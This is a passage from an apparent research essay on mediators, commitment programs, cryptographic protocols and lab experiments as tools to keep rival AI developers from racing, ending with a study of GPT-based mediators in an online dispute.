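Tennenholtz's players have no private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information, using an example adapted from a model of war. One country offers to divide a territory with a second country, whose army may be weak or strong. An inspection would prove how strong the army is, but it would also reveal which of two sites is the second country's weak point. Suppose the first country would gain 10 by attacking the weak point and lose 15 by attacking the other site. Guessing between them would yield an average of (10 − 15) / 2 = −2.5, so the first country does not attack. After an inspection, it would attack the weak point and gain 10.

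When parties can prove what they know easily and safely, private information tends to come out by itself. Strong parties prove their strength, so others infer that those who stay silent are weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. Unravelling fails in the example because a strong country may prefer war to exposing its weak point. Japan faced a similar choice before its war with Russia in 1904.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a program that reveals its private information only to a side whose program does the same, and then carries out an agreed action. Here, the first country's program would offer a fair division and leave the weak point alone. A side that submits any other program learns nothing, and the others punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players can then reach any feasible outcome that each prefers to being punished, including outcomes in which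 they waste nothing on conflict. The incentive constraint disappears because, in their model, a player can withhold its private information but cannot falsify it.

In the main example from the previous section, the best mediator prevented a race 87.5% of the time. With conditional disclosure, the developers would never race. Evenly matched developers could take 50 each, and a strong one could take 70 and leave a weak one 30. A strong developer would then expect (70 + 50) / 2 = 60, compared with 52.5 from a race, and a weak one would expect (30 + 50) / 2 = 40, compared with 17.5.

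Revealing a program's code may expose the secret before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other's full code and report only what the programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that no human institution or AI system was transparent enough, or could commit firmly enough, to meet their assumptions.

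### A mediator that pools competitors' data

Competitors can also give their data to a mediator that decides how much each learns. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, worked out the best way to do this for two retailers that sell to the same customers. In their example, each customer wants good A or good B and has two features. The first retailer sees only the first feature, and the second sees only the second. The customer numbers below are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of the example.

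| Features | Customers | Good wanted | Who offers it without sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 60 | A | Both retailers |
| 0 and 1 | 22 | B | Second retailer |
| 1 and 0 | 13 | B | First retailer |
| 1 and 1 | 5 | A | Neither |

Without shared data, each retailer does best by offering A when it sees a 0 and B when it sees a 1. Each sale brings a profit of 1, and a customer who gets the right offer from several sellers picks one at random. The next table shows the two retailers' profits when they compete only with each other and when they also face a giant that knows what every customer wants.

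| Data shared | First, no giant | Second, no giant | First, with giant | Second, with giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 26.5 | 31 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Only on customers neither would serve | 45.5 | 54.5 | 28.2 | 32.7 |

Without the giant, the second retailer refuses to share everything, because its profit would fall from 52 to 50. A mediator can solve this by telling the retailers only when a customer's features are both 1. Each retailer gains 2.5, and every customer gets the right offer, so no scheme could raise their total profit more.

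Competition from the giant changes the second retailer's mind. If one retailer makes the right offer, it has a one-in-two chance of winning the sale from the giant. If both do, the chance that one of them wins it rises to two in three. Each retailer loses some sales by helping the other, but gains more from the help it receives.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz proved that a simple mediator achieves the highest total profit possible under the participation and incentive constraints when the retailers' combined data identifies what each customer wants. Without a giant, the mediator shares all the data if neither retailer was earning more than half the possible profit. Otherwise, it gives the stronger retailer all the data and the weaker one only part. In the example, the first retailer would learn which good a customer wants about 85% of the time and otherwise rely on its own guess. This leaves the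 second retailer with 52 and raises the first one's profit to 48. When the combined data is incomplete, variants of the scheme are approximately optimal, but a giant can then sometimes make the retailers share less. The guarantees cover the retailers' profits but not their customers' welfare, and Gradwohl and Tennenholtz do not consider antitrust law.

### Replacing the mediator with messages

Rivals that cannot agree on a third party might prefer to do without one. In the 1990s, Bárány showed that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions by exchanging private messages. Forges obtained a similar result for games in which the players also have private information. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), Ben-Porath argued in 2003 that three players are enough if they can punish cheating.

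*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) gives general conditions. For protection against a single cheater, they come down to this:

| Players | What they need | What they can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | Private channels between each pair | The mediator's result, in a limited time |
| Three | Private channels, a punishment, and knowledge of each other's payoffs | The mediator's result, in a finite time on average |
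| Two | Cryptography, and players with limited computing power | An approximation, in a time that depends on its accuracy and on the payoffs |

With four players, a message can reach its recipient by several routes, so the recipient can rely on the majority version even if one player lies. With three, the recipient may get two conflicting versions and know that someone has lied, but not who. The players then depend on a threat that, if carried out, would leave everyone worse off than the agreement.

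Two players have nobody else to check with, and each sees every message between them. Talking can therefore achieve no more than a public announcement, which in the game of chicken achieved less than private advice.

A group needs more members to withstand collusion. To reach every mediated outcome even if any two players act together, it needs at least seven members, or five if it can punish deviations and knows everyone's payoffs. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) proves that smaller groups cannot reach some of these outcomes, though they may still reach others.

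### A cryptographic mediator for two

Encryption lets two players exchange messages that only one of them can read. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen credit Dodis, Halevi and Rabin with first proposing, in 2000, that a cryptographic protocol could replace the mediator in two-player games.

In the game of chicken, the developers start with a list of the three pairs of moves the mediator would have drawn from: Hold and Hold, Hold and Race, Race and Hold. Developer A shuffles the list, encrypts every move with its own key and sends the list to B. B picks a pair at random without being able to read it. B then disguises A's move from that pair and sends it back, so that A can decrypt the move but cannot tell which pair B picked.

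B then adds a secret random number to its own half, which the encryption allows even though B cannot read that half. A decrypts the sum and returns it, and B subtracts the number to find its move. At each step, the developers attach *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that they followed the instructions and reveal nothing else.

A learns its move first, so it could stop the protocol before B learns its own. The protocol needs a punishment to deter this, and here B can punish A by racing. If A has drawn "Hold", it expects a payoff of 4 from continuing and at most 2 if it stops and B races, so it continues. B's threat is believable because racing is its best reply if A holds.

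In other games, the punishment would also hurt the player that carries it out, so its rival may not believe the threat. Hubáček and colleagues proved that, for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats. A cryptographic protocol also fails if one side can break the encryption.

Players need much less from each other if they accept a machine as a go-between. Lehrer (1996) showed that a machine that makes no random choices, takes private inputs and announces its output publicly can produce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. The public output can carry private advice because each player reads it together with its own secret input. More recently, *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, by Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, proposed having blockchain programs draw the moves.

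### Computing on secret inputs

These protocols belong to the wider field of *secure multi-party computation*. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Dodis and Rabin describe how parties that distrust each other jointly evaluate a function of their inputs. Each party receives an output, and the aim is for none of them to learn more than that output reveals.

Suppose three developers want to know their total computing use last month, but none will reveal its own figure. They used 20, 50 and 35 units. Each splits its figure into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, ignoring the thousands. The first developer, for example, splits 20 into 412, 731 and 877, which add up to 2,020. Each developer then keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

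| | Piece held by first | Piece held by second | Piece held by third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's 20 | 412 | 731 | 877 |
| Second developer's 50 | 305 | 118 | 627 |
| Third developer's 35 | 950 | 264 | 821 |
| Sum, ignoring thousands | 667 | 113 | 325 |

Each developer announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 1,105, so the total is 105. The first developer can work out that the other two used 85 between them, but not how much each used. If there were only two developers, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total, whatever protocol they used.

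Similar methods can handle multiplication, and the parties can combine additions and multiplications to do any calculation with a fixed number of steps. Two developers could therefore use cryptography to run the scheme of Hörner and colleagues. Each would enter "strong" or "weak", and the protocol would either divide the computing budget or end the talks. The protocol would not make one more proposal after ending the talks, which a human mediator would be tempted to do, but the developers could run it again.

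### Secret inputs can still be false

If the second developer had entered 5 instead of 50, the total would have been 60 and nobody would have noticed an error. Zero-knowledge proofs of the kind described above would not catch this either, because they can show that a developer correctly processed the number it entered, but not that the number matches what happened in its data centres.

Replacing a mediator with a protocol therefore doesn't remove the incentive constraint. If a protocol ran the scheme of Hörner and colleagues, it would still have to deter weak developers from claiming to be strong, so it could do no better than the mediator. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes weak mediators, which accept whatever type a player reports, from strong ones, which can verify it, and a protocol by itself can replace only the weak kind.

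Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that firms give the mediator their true data. They defend this partly by arguing that a service provider that pools firms' data often hosts it already. A cloud company that hosts a developer's training runs could likewise confirm roughly how much computing power the runs use, but a developer with its own data centres has no outside host to do this.

They also argue that a firm will notice when false data leads to poor recommendations, and can threaten to leave. Retailers can check a recommendation against their sales, but a developer that hides a training run may escape notice until it releases the model, and for longer if it uses the model only internally. Before rivals could rely on a protocol's output, they would need a way to verify its inputs, such as an inspector or hardware that signs a record of the software it has run.

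## Theory: when a mediator adds nothing or does harm

No mediator or protocol can bring about every agreement that would leave two rivals better off. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* for a buyer and a seller who each know only what a deal is worth to themselves. Later work identified cases in which a mediator achieves no more than the parties could by talking to each other, and others in which the prospect of talks makes rivals more dangerous to each other.

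### Gains that every mediator must give up

Suppose one developer (the seller) could delay a release in exchange for computing power from another (the buyer). The seller's loss from the delay and the buyer's benefit from it are each between 0 and 1. All amounts are equally likely, and each developer knows only its own. A deal is worthwhile if the buyer's benefit exceeds the seller's loss, which is true half the time. If the developers made every worthwhile deal, their combined net gain would average 1/6.

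A mediator who recommended every worthwhile deal would have to leave the developers more profit than the deals produce. A buyer with value *v* would get a deal with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could report *v*, pay the same price as that buyer, and keep the difference in value whenever a deal went through. To prevent this, the mediator must let the buyer's expected profit rise with its value at the rate *v*, so a buyer with value *v* must expect at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 by the same reasoning, so the developers would need an expected profit of 1/3 in total to report honestly, but the deals yield only 1/6. An outsider could cover the shortfall, but the subsidy would be as large as the gains from the deals.

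Without a subsidy, the mediator's best plan is to recommend a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64 (about 0.141), compared with 0.167 if every worthwhile deal went ahead. The developers miss 44% of worthwhile deals but lose only 16% of the gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

A buyer and a seller can do as well without a mediator as with the best one. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a procedure in which both sides submit sealed offers and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45. It sells to a buyer with a value of 0.6, who offers 0.48, but not to one with a value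 of 0.5, who offers 0.42. They trade exactly when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's cost, as they would under the best mediator.

The procedure has many other equilibria, some of them much less efficient, so a mediator could still help by pointing the developers to a good one, though people may not need the help. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects behaved much as this equilibrium predicts and captured a large part of the gains. Even a price fixed in advance at 1/2, which either side could refuse, would yield an average gain of 1/8, three-quarters of what is possible. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains whenever the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

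The theorem applies only when the possible values and costs overlap. If everyone knows that the lowest possible value of a delay to the buyer exceeds its highest possible cost to the seller, any price in between always works. Likewise, developers who all agreed that an unrestrained race was worse than the most burdensome form of pacing could adopt standard terms without revealing anything. Agreement is hard when some developers might be better off without a deal.

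Other assumptions also matter:

- **A continuous range of values.** If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Any small chance of values in between makes this impossible again.
- **Money worth the same to everyone.** Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade is possible under some more general assumptions about how people value goods and money.
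- **Parties who know their own minds.** In *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024), a mediator goes back and forth, helping each party discover in private what a settlement is worth to it while also proposing terms. This always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee.
- **One owner.** Lecture notes on the theorem from Ohio State University give an example in which two people each own half of an object. Both report what it is worth to them, and whoever reports more buys the other's half for a third of the reported value. Neither knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so the temptations to overstate and understate cancel out.

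The last two may suit AI developers. Few companies can know in advance what a year's delay would cost them, so a mediator who helped them work it out would add something. Two developers could also trade more efficiently if they started with equal shares of a joint computing allowance than if one of them started with all of it.

### Private costs and resolve

A mediator who only carries messages between rivals who can fight adds nothing if each side is unsure only about the other's cost of fighting. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved that in this case a mediator who relies on what the sides say can achieve exactly the same outcomes as direct talks. The result also covers uncertainty about a side's resolve, its ideological commitment or how much it values the prize.

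Their example involves two countries, but it works equally well for developers. Developer A proposes how to divide a computing budget of 100, and developer B either accepts or races. In a race, A has a 40% chance of winning the whole budget and B has a 60% chance. Racing costs A 10, which both know. It costs B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. The higher figure might reflect a greater fear of accidents or less patient investors. B therefore expects either 60 − 10 = 50 or 60 − 50 = 10 from a race.

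A can offer 50, which B always accepts, or 10, which B accepts only if its cost is high. Offering 50 leaves A with 50. Offering 10 gives A 90 half the time and a race worth 40 − 10 = 30 the other half, for an average of 60. So A offers 10, and they race half the time.

Suppose a mediator asks B about its cost. If the mediator passes the answer on, A will offer 50 when B's cost is low and 10 when it is high, so B gains 40 by hiding a high cost. If the mediator passes nothing on, A knows no more than before and offers 10. Fey and Ramsay found that this result holds for any number of meetings, for private or public messages, and for a mediator who favours one side, peace or even war.

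In the proof, both sides announce their costs, and a public lottery like the one in direct talks selects the recommendation the mediator would have made. If either side departs from the recommendation, both reject the settlement and fight. This last step is demanding because it requires both sides to reject a settlement they might both prefer to war.

The sides lose nothing by announcing their costs openly in this way. B's payoff from a race depends on its own cost and on odds that both sides know, so learning A's cost would not change which offers B accepts. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, by contrast, the mediator's secrecy changes what a developer expects from a race, and a strong developer accepts an equal split only because its rival might be strong too. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019), which Ramsay wrote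 with two of Hörner's co-authors, gives the same explanation.

A mediator's value to AI developers therefore depends on what the developers are unsure about. The capabilities of an unreleased model, the number of chips in a data centre and the quality of a secret training method all affect how a rival would fare in a race, so a mediator who keeps such facts confidential may help. How much a chief executive fears a catastrophe, or how long a board would tolerate falling behind, mainly affects the developer's own willingness to race, so if uncertainty about this is what prevents an agreement, the developers might as well talk directly.

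A mediator with its own sources of information can help. In the example above, a neutral mediator who knew B's cost could tell A the truth, and A would always make an offer that B accepted. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and war-gaming results with both governments to persuade them that neither would gain from a war. Embedded evaluators could gather independent information about models and computing power, but they would find it much harder to observe resolve, which outsiders mostly learn about from the people who have a reason to misstate it.

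Fey and Ramsay accept that rivals may want a go-between for other reasons. Some governments have no embassies in each other's capitals, and others would suffer at home if they met openly. A facilitator can solve these problems.

### Which mediators a rival will believe

Independent information is useful only if the side that hears it believes the mediator. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that a mediator who wants only peace will often not be believed.

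The numbers below come from Kydd's illustrations, scaled to a computing budget of 100. A holds 60 and B holds 40, but B may be willing to race for more, and A has to decide how much to offer it. A has a 40% chance of winning a race. Racing would cost A 30 and B anything from 0 to 40, with every amount equally likely, and only B knows its own cost. If that cost is at least 20, B would settle for the 40 it already has. A mediator has a clue, correct 60% of the time, about whether B's cost is above or below 20.

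If A trusts the mediator, A's best offer is 50 when the mediator says B is reluctant to race and about 58 when it says B is determined. Suppose the clue suggests that B is reluctant. If the mediator reports this, A offers 50 and the chance of a race is 20%. If the mediator lies, A offers 58 and the chance falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about preventing a race will therefore say that B is determined whatever the clue suggests. A can work this out, so it ignores the mediator's report.

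A mediator that also wants A to keep a large share has a reason to tell the truth, because A loses about 8 from the lie. If the mediator, like A, would lose 30 from a race, it is honest in both cases when it cares roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as A does about the division. If it cares less than that, it exaggerates B's resolve in order to keep the peace. If it cares more, it understates B's resolve so that A won't give anything away.

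In this example, an honest mediator does not make a race less likely, although Kydd presents credible mediation as a way to reduce the chance of conflict. With an honest mediator, the chance of a race is 20% when the clue suggests that B is reluctant and 5% when it suggests that B is determined. The two clues are equally likely, so the average is 12.5%. Without any advice, A would offer 55, and the chance of a race would also be 12.5%. Honest advice helps A match its offers more closely to B's resolve, but whether it also reduces conflict depends on the particular numbers.

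Kydd's cases also show that a mediator may not be believed even when telling the truth. In 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's closeness to Serbia, though he notes that another scholar doubts both that closeness and the importance of the invasion threat.

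Bias towards one side helps in some kinds of mediation, but it can make a mediator ineffective at building trust. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd considered mediators that try to convince each party that the other can be trusted to cooperate. In a single round, a mediator with no intrinsic commitment to honesty is believable only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and is not too averse to conflict. A mediator that favours either side or wants only cooperation is ineffective. One that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of bias or indifference.

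The two results concern different messages. A side that heeds a warning that its rival will fight has to give something up, so it wants the warning to come from a mediator who favors it. When a mediator instead assures each side that the other is trustworthy, both take a risk by acting on the assurance, and a mediator who favors one side might give it in order to expose the other.

Other researchers dispute how much bias helps, even when a mediator is giving warnings. Rauchhaus (2006) defined bias differently in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* and concluded that impartial mediators will generally do better. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues started from Kydd's model but added other sources of credibility. For example, they argued that deception is riskier for democratic governments because their news media are more likely to expose it.

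Bias also cannot make a mediator useful if the mediator depends on the parties for information. Fey and Ramsay pointed out that if A believes the mediator, a reluctant B has a strong incentive to deceive the mediator. B can safely confide only in a mediator whom A does not believe, and such a mediator cannot influence A's offer.

An organisation founded to prevent an AI race may therefore struggle to persuade a leading developer that its rival is about to abandon an agreement. The leader would be more likely to believe a technical adviser it had chosen, but the rival would not be more likely to believe that adviser, so each might need its own adviser with access to the same evidence. An evaluator could also build a reputation for accuracy if it reported regularly and its findings could be checked against later model releases. It would then not want to risk that reputation by exaggerating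 when it was convenient.

### Racing before the talks begin

The discussion so far has treated each side's strength as fixed, but developers decide how much to invest before they negotiate, and their expectations of the negotiations affect that decision. To study this effect, Meirowitz and colleagues extended the model of Hörner and colleagues with an earlier stage in which each side secretly chooses whether to invest in becoming strong.

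In the main example from the theory of mediation above, two developers divide a computing budget of 100, a race wastes 30, and a strong developer racing a weak one takes the remaining 70. Suppose both start out weak and each can become strong by spending 12.5 on a secret crash programme.

If the developers cannot talk, each demands a share of the budget. Strong developers demand 70 and weak ones demand 30. Two weak developers split what remains equally, so each gets 50. Two strong developers make incompatible demands and race. In equilibrium, each developer runs the crash programme with probability 50%, so they race 25% of the time.

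Direct talks make things worse. An unprepared developer gets 50 from a weak rival and 30 from a strong one, as it did without talks. Only the risk that a strong developer will end up in a race deters it from running the programme. With these numbers, developers are indifferent about becoming strong only when that risk is one half. If talks settle some disputes between strong pairs, the risk falls, and more developers become strong until it returns to one half.

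Suppose the talks settle one in eleven of the disputes between strong pairs. The share of strong developers then rises to 55%, and the overall chance of a race is 0.55 × 0.5 = 27.5%. The talks make a race between two strong developers less likely, but they also make strong pairs more common. Meirowitz and colleagues showed that this happens with any direct talks that make peace more likely at given levels of strength, provided that the cost of becoming strong is neither too low nor too high. In this example, it has to lie between about 11.4 and 14.

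A mediator makes the crash programme worthwhile for fewer developers, because its scheme gives weak developers more than they would get without it and strong ones no more than they would get from racing.

| | Chance that a developer becomes strong | Chance of a race | Combined payoff after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 80 |
| Direct talks | 55% | 27.5% | 78 |
| Mediator | 44% | 16% | 84 |

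Meirowitz and colleagues proved that a mediator who tries only to settle the dispute at hand discourages investment in strength as much as any third party could without money or information of its own. The mediator must be able to walk away when both sides report being strong. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator will fail to walk away, or that the sides will negotiate again afterwards, because the mediator can compensate by planning to walk away more often.

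If the same logic holds for AI, announcing a summit on pacing could encourage developers to train larger models first, to arrive in a stronger position. A summit where all developers openly disclose their positions would be the riskiest kind. The size of this effect is uncertain, because developers also invest to win customers and would keep doing so whatever they expected from negotiations.

The model also assumes that nobody can see a rival's preparations. Secrecy rules out deterrence, because a developer would secretly skip the investment if it expected peace and secretly invest if it expected its rival to stay weak. Meirowitz and colleagues left open whether inspections would lead to more investment or less. That question matters for AI because verification would change what developers know about one another before they negotiate as well as after they sign.

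### Deals that one side will later want to break

Even a believable mediator with perfect information cannot solve a commitment problem. Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B, and both know all the payoffs that follow. If they race now, A gets 60 and B gets 20. If both pace and keep to their agreement, A gets 65 and B gets 35. But pacing gives B time to catch up, and a year from now B could resume racing and get 70, leaving A with 10.

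B will gain 35 by breaking its promise, so A expects only 10 from signing, compared with 60 from racing. A therefore races, and both do worse than they would if B could commit to keeping its promise. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator's advice would not change this. B cannot buy A's consent in advance either, because a race next year would leave the two with 80 in total, no more than a race today.

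A penalty of more than 35 for breaking the agreement would solve the problem. B might, for example, deposit computing credits with an arbitrator, who would hand them to A after a breach. If a verifier caught only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed 70. A mediator could help the developers negotiate these terms, but the deposit and the inspections would be what deters breaches.

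A powerful mediator may pressure B into signing without changing what B will want a year later. Hörner and colleagues quote Kelman's warning that settlements reached through a mediator's leverage may not last, because the parties comply with the mediator without changing their own attitudes.

Information does help when A is unsure what B wants. If B might prefer mutual pacing to winning a race, a credible mediator could reassure A, as in Kydd's work on trust.

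| Obstacle | Does a mediator help? | What else the sides need |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's value from a deal is private | Only up to a limit, which sealed offers can also reach | A subsidy, more evenly shared ownership, or common knowledge that a deal is worthwhile |
| Costs of racing or resolve are private | No, if it relies on what the sides say | Independent information from a source that the listener believes |
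| Relative strength is private | Often, if it keeps secrets and can walk away | No other way for rivals to learn the secrets |
| Sides can secretly build strength before talks | Yes, while direct talks may make this worse | A mediator that the sides expect before they invest |
| One side will later gain by breaking the deal | No | A penalty larger than the gain, and a verifier to detect breaches |

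## Controlled experiments with human and AI mediators

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the scheme of Hörner and colleagues on 144 people, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. As in the main example above, two players divide 100, a fight wastes 30, and a strong player who fights a weak one takes the remaining 70. In theory, a mediator who can only make recommendations should bring about a settlement 87.5% of the time when half the players are strong. The subjects were more honest with the mediator than with each other, but they did not settle more often.

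### The test

The subjects came to the laboratory in 12 groups of 12. In six groups, each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in any round, and in the other six a one-in-three chance. In every round, the computer assigned new strengths and paired the players randomly and anonymously. After ten practice rounds without communication, each subject played 20 rounds under each of three procedures.

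When players messaged each other directly, each told the other it was strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. If the two demands added up to more than 100, the players fought.

With the computer mediator, the players privately sent the same messages to a program that followed the best scheme in the theory. The scheme stayed on display in the room. When half the players are strong, this is the scheme set out earlier. When a third are strong, the program splits the budget equally between two players who report weakness and recommends a 70–30 split to three-quarters of mismatched pairs. It ends mediation for all other pairs. If everyone complies, 77.8% of pairs settle.

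With the human mediator, a third subject heard the messages and was then free to recommend 50 each, recommend 70 for one player and 30 for the other, or walk away. Mediators earned 60 points if both players accepted their recommendation, 40 if they walked away and 20 if a player rejected it, so they had some reason to walk away when they thought a rejection was likely. A session lasted about 90 minutes, and subjects earned $28 on average.

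| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Pairs that settled | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that settled | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

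Confidentiality made players more honest, as the theory predicts. Weak players admitted their weakness about twice as often to the computer as to their rivals. But the small difference in settlement rates between pairs who used the computer and pairs who messaged each other directly could easily be due to chance, and pairs with a human mediator settled significantly less often than pairs who dealt with each other directly.

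Direct talks performed roughly as expected, but mediation fell short. This version of direct talks lacked the public lottery that the best direct talks require. Casella and colleagues calculated one equilibrium for it in which 59% of pairs settle when half the players are strong, close to the 57% they observed.

### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

When half the players were strong, the computer's scheme failed in two ways. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so more pairs looked strong and the computer ended mediation more often than it would have with honest reports. Strong players who reported their strength truthfully also rejected more than a third of the equal splits the computer recommended.

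Those rejections made sense. If everyone is honest, a strong player who hears "50 each" can also expect 50 from a fight, so it has no reason to prefer either. The computer recommends an equal split to half of the pairs that both report strength, but to only three-eighths of the pairs whose reports differ. A weak player facing a strong one is therefore more likely to get a recommendation of 50 by lying than by being honest. If one weak player in ten lies, the chance that a strong player who hears "50 each" faces a weak rival rises from 42.9% to 43.7%. A fight is then worth 50.3, and the strong player does better to reject. If all strong players reason this way, the settlement rate falls from 87.5% to 53%.

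Even if lies were very rare, the settlement rate in this example would still drop to about 56%. Casella and colleagues proved that whenever the best scheme depends on hiding the rival's strength, an honest strong player does better by rejecting if there is any lying by either type.

Perfect honesty would not guarantee peace either. If a strong player expects other strong players to reject an equal split, it gains nothing by accepting one against them, because they will fight anyway. Against a weak player, accepting gives it 50, when rejecting would have given it 70. It is therefore also an equilibrium for strong players to reject every equal split. The same program has many other equilibria, with widely different rates of honesty and settlement. The theory identifies the most peaceful one, but nothing in the scheme steers players towards it.

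When only a third of the players were strong, the computer never hid anything, and the trouble came mostly from its threat to refuse mediation. In an earlier draft, Casella and colleagues counted 228 refusals to mediate in 720 disputes, and calculated that there would have been 107 if every weak player had been honest. About three in ten strong players also failed to report their strength and then usually refused an equal split. They lost nothing by doing this, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak one whether they settle or fight. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have preferred to start the fight themselves than leave that decision to the computer.

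Most departures from the best strategy likewise reduced a player's earnings very little. When half the players were strong, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones earned within 5% of the most they could have earned, given how the others played. Only 11% of weak players would have come that close by choosing at random, so the subjects were not simply confused. Under this scheme, a lapse that loses a player little can still prevent the pair from settling.

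More calculating players might even have done worse. Honest strong players accepted 64% of equal splits, although they would have earned slightly more against the opponents they faced by rejecting them all. Caution doesn't seem to explain this, because the players who accepted most often were not the ones who played most safely elsewhere in the experiment.

### Leaving room for lies

A scheme that is optimal in theory has no margin for error, so Casella and colleagues suggest adding some slack to its constraints. They did not test such a version in their experiment, but the model shows how much the slack would reduce the scheme's theoretical performance. The table compares three schemes when half the players are strong. The last column assumes that strong players report truthfully and expect one another to accept.

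| Scheme | Mismatched pairs offered 50 each | Strong pairs offered 50 each | Pairs that settle if all comply | Share of weak players who can lie before strong ones reject 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in theory | 37.5% | 50% | 87.5% | None |
| Some slack | 25% | 35% | 84% | 12.5% |
| No concealment | None | 20% | 80% | 75% |

Under the middle scheme, a weak player also expects more from telling the truth (42.5) than from lying (41.25). Providing this incentive lowers the chance of peace by less than four percentage points. But in the experiment, 43% of weak players did not admit their weakness to the computer, far more than this scheme could tolerate. A scheme that doesn't hide the rival's strength could tolerate that much lying, but without this concealment the mediator has no advantage over the best direct talks.

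The same weakness affects the finding of Meirowitz and colleagues that the prospect of mediation discourages rivals from building up strength, because their mediator uses the same kind of concealment. A mediator between AI developers therefore could not rely on a calculation that assumes every lab chief tells the truth and expects the others to do so. Checking even part of what the developers report would help by reducing the amount of lying the scheme has to withstand.

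The human mediators were also less willing to walk away. When half the players were strong and both players in a pair reported strength, the computer walked away half the time and the human mediators 36% of the time. When a third were strong, the computer always walked away from such pairs, while the human mediators preferred making another proposal even more strongly than before. Weak players also lied more to the human mediators than to the computer. This fits Hörner and colleagues' warning that a mediator who can't commit to quitting gets less honesty. However, the human mediators were also inexperienced and had no announced rule, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

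Casella and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which only one side had private information and a mediator garbled that side's messages by a fixed rule. In that experiment, mediation increased honesty and moderately improved payoffs.

### AI mediators as finders of trades

The players in these games had a single budget to divide, so one side's gain from a settlement was the other's loss. Many real negotiations cover several issues, and a mediator can make both sides better off by noticing that each cares most about a different issue. Recent experiments with language models mostly test this kind of mediation.

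In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by the AI model GPT-4o. The buyer believed that the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller believed that the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered. The buyer's priorities were fixed, with 57 points on the refund.

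Hale and Gratch assigned 55 sellers to an AI mediator, 50 to a human mediator and 59 to none. The human mediators were crowd workers without professional training. A small version of GPT-5 followed the AI-mediated conversations and decided when to step in, and the full model wrote the mediator's messages.

| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 54.2% | 58.0% | 47.3% |
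| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | – | 7% | 38% |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The difference in trade-off suggestions is much clearer. In one case, the AI asked whether the buyer would post a short apology if the seller removed its review and gave a 20% store credit. A typical human mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise, without saying how.

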